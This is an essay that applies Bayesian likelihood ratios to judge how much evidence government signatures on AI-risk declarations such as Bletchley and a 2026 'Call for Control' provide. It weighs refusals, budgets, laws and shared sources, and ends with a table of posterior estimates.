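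Giving reasons helps readers avoid counting shared information twice. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models experts who report one after another and share some of their information. Readers who see only the conclusions have to discount every report by the same factor, but if they also see the reasons, they can ignore what they have already heard and give full weight to what is new. Explaining takes effort, so experts in the model need an incentive to do it, which the reader can provide by committing in advance to ignore unexplained reports.

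Nobody holds governments to such a rule. The Bletchley signatories gave no evidence for their sentence on catastrophic harm. The leaders who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models did cite incidents and warnings, but they all cited the same ones, which the news had already reported.

### When signing is cheap

The examples so far assume that only convinced governments sign, but an unconvinced government loses little by signing a non-binding text and may annoy the host by refusing. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) noted that the French announcement of the Paris declaration in November 2026 included no timetable or sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the signatories also did not agree on shared limits on risk.

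If convinced governments sign 95 percent of the time and unconvinced ones 90 percent, each signature has a likelihood ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06. The combined ratio for 28 independent signatures is only about 4.5, and even that figure assumes that every government's belief is correct.

If governments' assessments are only as reliable as in the earlier examples, their signatures are much weaker evidence. When the risk is real, 60 percent of governments are convinced, so 93 percent sign. When it isn't, 40 percent are convinced and 92 percent sign. Twenty-eight such signatures have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.4, even though every government made its own assessment.

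The Bletchley text was easy for an unconvinced government to accept. The signatories promised to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks, which implies that they didn't yet have one. Sunak, quoted by the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade, said the powers had agreed on "the urgency behind understanding the risks". Even a minister who thought the danger was probably imaginary could support investigating it.

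### Refusals and dissents

When signing commits a government to little, a refusal can be far more informative than a signature. On the same assumptions, convinced governments refuse 5 percent of the time and unconvinced ones 10 percent, so a refusal halves the odds that the risk is real. It would take about 13 signatures to offset one refusal.

That calculation fails if governments refuse for reasons unrelated to the danger. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the November meeting that produced the Paris declaration, but the United States didn't sign. Given President Trump's opposition to global control of AI, his administration would probably have refused whether or not it was worried, so its refusal adds almost no evidence.

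A dissent is more useful if the government explains what it found. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in criminal investigations, works through a case in which witnesses who may lie report the colours of balls from an unknown box. Two reports of white each multiply the odds in favour of one box by about 3.8. A single report of black then cuts those odds to about a fifth, from about 14 to 3. A reassuring result published by a government that had tested a model would deserve similar weight to the report of black.

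Dissent can also make the remaining signatures more convincing. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied police line-ups, assuming that a witness picks a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. But if the police run the line-up badly, perhaps by making the suspect conspicuous, witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If this happens in just one line-up in 10,000, ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three, because such complete agreement suggests a bad line-up.

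Signatures on a joint text are weak evidence if the text is so mild that any government would sign it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a text is that mild, in which case each government signs 99 percent of the time whatever it believes. Otherwise each government judges separately, signing 60 percent of the time if the risk is real and 40 percent if it isn't. If all 28 governments sign, the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, meaning that the result is about equally likely whether or not the risk is real. If 25 sign and three refuse, the result is about three times as likely if the risk is real, because three refusals would be very unlikely for a text that mild.

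No delegation at Bletchley is known to have refused to sign, but negotiators had already softened the wording. We also can't tell how many of the governments Britain didn't invite would have objected.

### Budgets and laws

Spending money or passing binding laws is stronger evidence that a government is convinced than signing a declaration. Suppose 40 percent of convinced governments pay for serious testing of frontier models, and 20 percent of unconvinced ones do so anyway, perhaps to attract companies. Each testing budget then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Two independent budgets have a combined ratio of 4, nearly as much as the 28 signatures in the example above, and three have a ratio of 8.

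Binding law can be even stronger evidence, because it imposes costs on a country's own companies and may be hard for later governments to repeal. But that depends on the law's purpose. Much of the EU's AI Act concerns ordinary uses of AI, so only its duties on the most powerful general-purpose models are much evidence of concern about catastrophe.

On these numbers, a government that signs but doesn't pay for testing has a combined ratio of about 0.8, so its record is slight evidence against the risk. This inference isn't fair for a poor country, which couldn't afford a laboratory however worried it was.

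Spending also can't show that a belief is true. A government that spends heavily is probably sincere, but it may have taken its view from a mistaken ally. If three expensive programmes are all based on the same bad briefing, they are no better evidence about AI than the briefing itself.

### When a copied endorsement counts

A government that copies its position from others still adds evidence if it chose its source well. Suppose two groups of experts disagree, and a government without its own specialists compares their past forecasts before deciding which to believe. If it picks the right group 60 percent of the time, its choice has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as the assessments in the first example. At Bletchley the host supplied both the briefing and the draft, so many delegations may have had few other sources to compare.

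A government can also check part of someone else's work. Suppose its officials would find a fatal flaw in a mistaken warning 30 percent of the time and would never reject a sound one. Their endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Five independent reviews of this kind would have a combined ratio of about 6, even if all five governments started from the same paper. In practice, reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same flaws, so the real figure would be lower.

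An endorsement is also stronger evidence of concern if the government could have refused and was willing to accept the diplomatic consequences. Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025 and stayed out of the Call in September 2026, so we know that it doesn't sign everything. Canada has signed all eight joint texts since 2023. It may be more worried, but we learn little from the signature of a government that always signs. Canada's safety institute is better evidence of its concern.

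### Origin and truth

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a poor source, but chemists later confirmed the ring by other means.

Some critics of the Bletchley Declaration make a similar mistake when they treat evidence of lobbying as evidence that AI is safe. If all 28 governments copied one source, their signatures together have the same likelihood ratio as that source's warning. If the source would have given the same warning whatever the truth, the ratio is 1, and the declaration gives us no reason to change our beliefs. The signatures would be evidence of safety, with a ratio below 1, only if the source were more likely to give a warning when there was no danger than when there was, which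 is a strange thing to assume even about a company that profits from alarm.

The opposite mistake is to treat wide endorsement as confirmation. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim relied largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had talked to German intelligence and later admitted lying. More governments could have repeated the claim from the same source without making it any more likely to be true.

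The origin of a belief matters when the belief is the evidence. If our only reason to think AI is dangerous is that governments say so, we need to know why they say so. Once we have test results or a record of a breach, we can judge those directly, and it no longer matters much which governments signed.

### Bletchley and the Call for Control

We now apply these ratios to the two texts, using what each government is known to have done. The ratios measure how much evidence the signatures add for somebody who hasn't read the assessments behind them. Each separate assessment again has a ratio of 1.5.

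Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Britain had published a study of catastrophic risk, and the United States had commissioned one that wasn't finished. The ratio is 1.5 if we count only Britain's assessment and about 2.3 if we also count the American one. The second figure is generous, because people at the same AI companies had talked to both teams. Security agencies in other countries may also have done secret assessments. Three of these would bring the total to five and the ratio to about 7.6.

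The remaining signatures add little evidence. If a government has a 93 percent chance of signing when the risk is real and a 92 percent chance when it isn't, the 26 other signatures together multiply the odds that the risk is real by only about 1.3, even if every government assessed it independently.

The leaders who signed the Call in September 2026 knew much more, after several real incidents, but their information also overlapped more. The Straits Times listed what had reached them all at once: the incidents, the chief executives' warnings, and a statement on 8 September by Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety executive, put the chance above 10 percent.

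If the signatories relied only on this news, a reader who has already accounted for it should learn nothing from their signatures, and the ratio is 1. Singapore and Canada had institutes that were publishing technical work, so counting two separate assessments gives about 2.3. Adding the newer institutes in Australia and Germany and the European Commission's AI Office gives 7.6, a generous upper limit because the German institute was three months old and the leaders cited no national assessment. The leaders also wrote of "serious" rather than catastrophic risks, which lowers the ratio for catastrophe further.

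| Text | Separate assessments counted | Likelihood ratio | From 10 percent | From 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, low | 1 | 1.5 | 14% | 1.5% |
| Bletchley, middle | 2 | 2.3 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Bletchley, high | 5 | 7.6 | 46% | 7% |
| Call for Control, low | 0 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Call for Control, middle | 2 | 2.3 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Call for Control, high | 5 | 7.6 | 46% | 7% |

The results depend heavily on the ratio of 1.5. The British papers of October 2023 concluded that nobody could rule out an existential threat. Officials might have written that even if the danger were tiny, so the papers' ratio could be close to 1. An assessment by a government that tested many models and published its methods might deserve a ratio of 10, which would make it stronger evidence than the five assessments in the high estimates combined.
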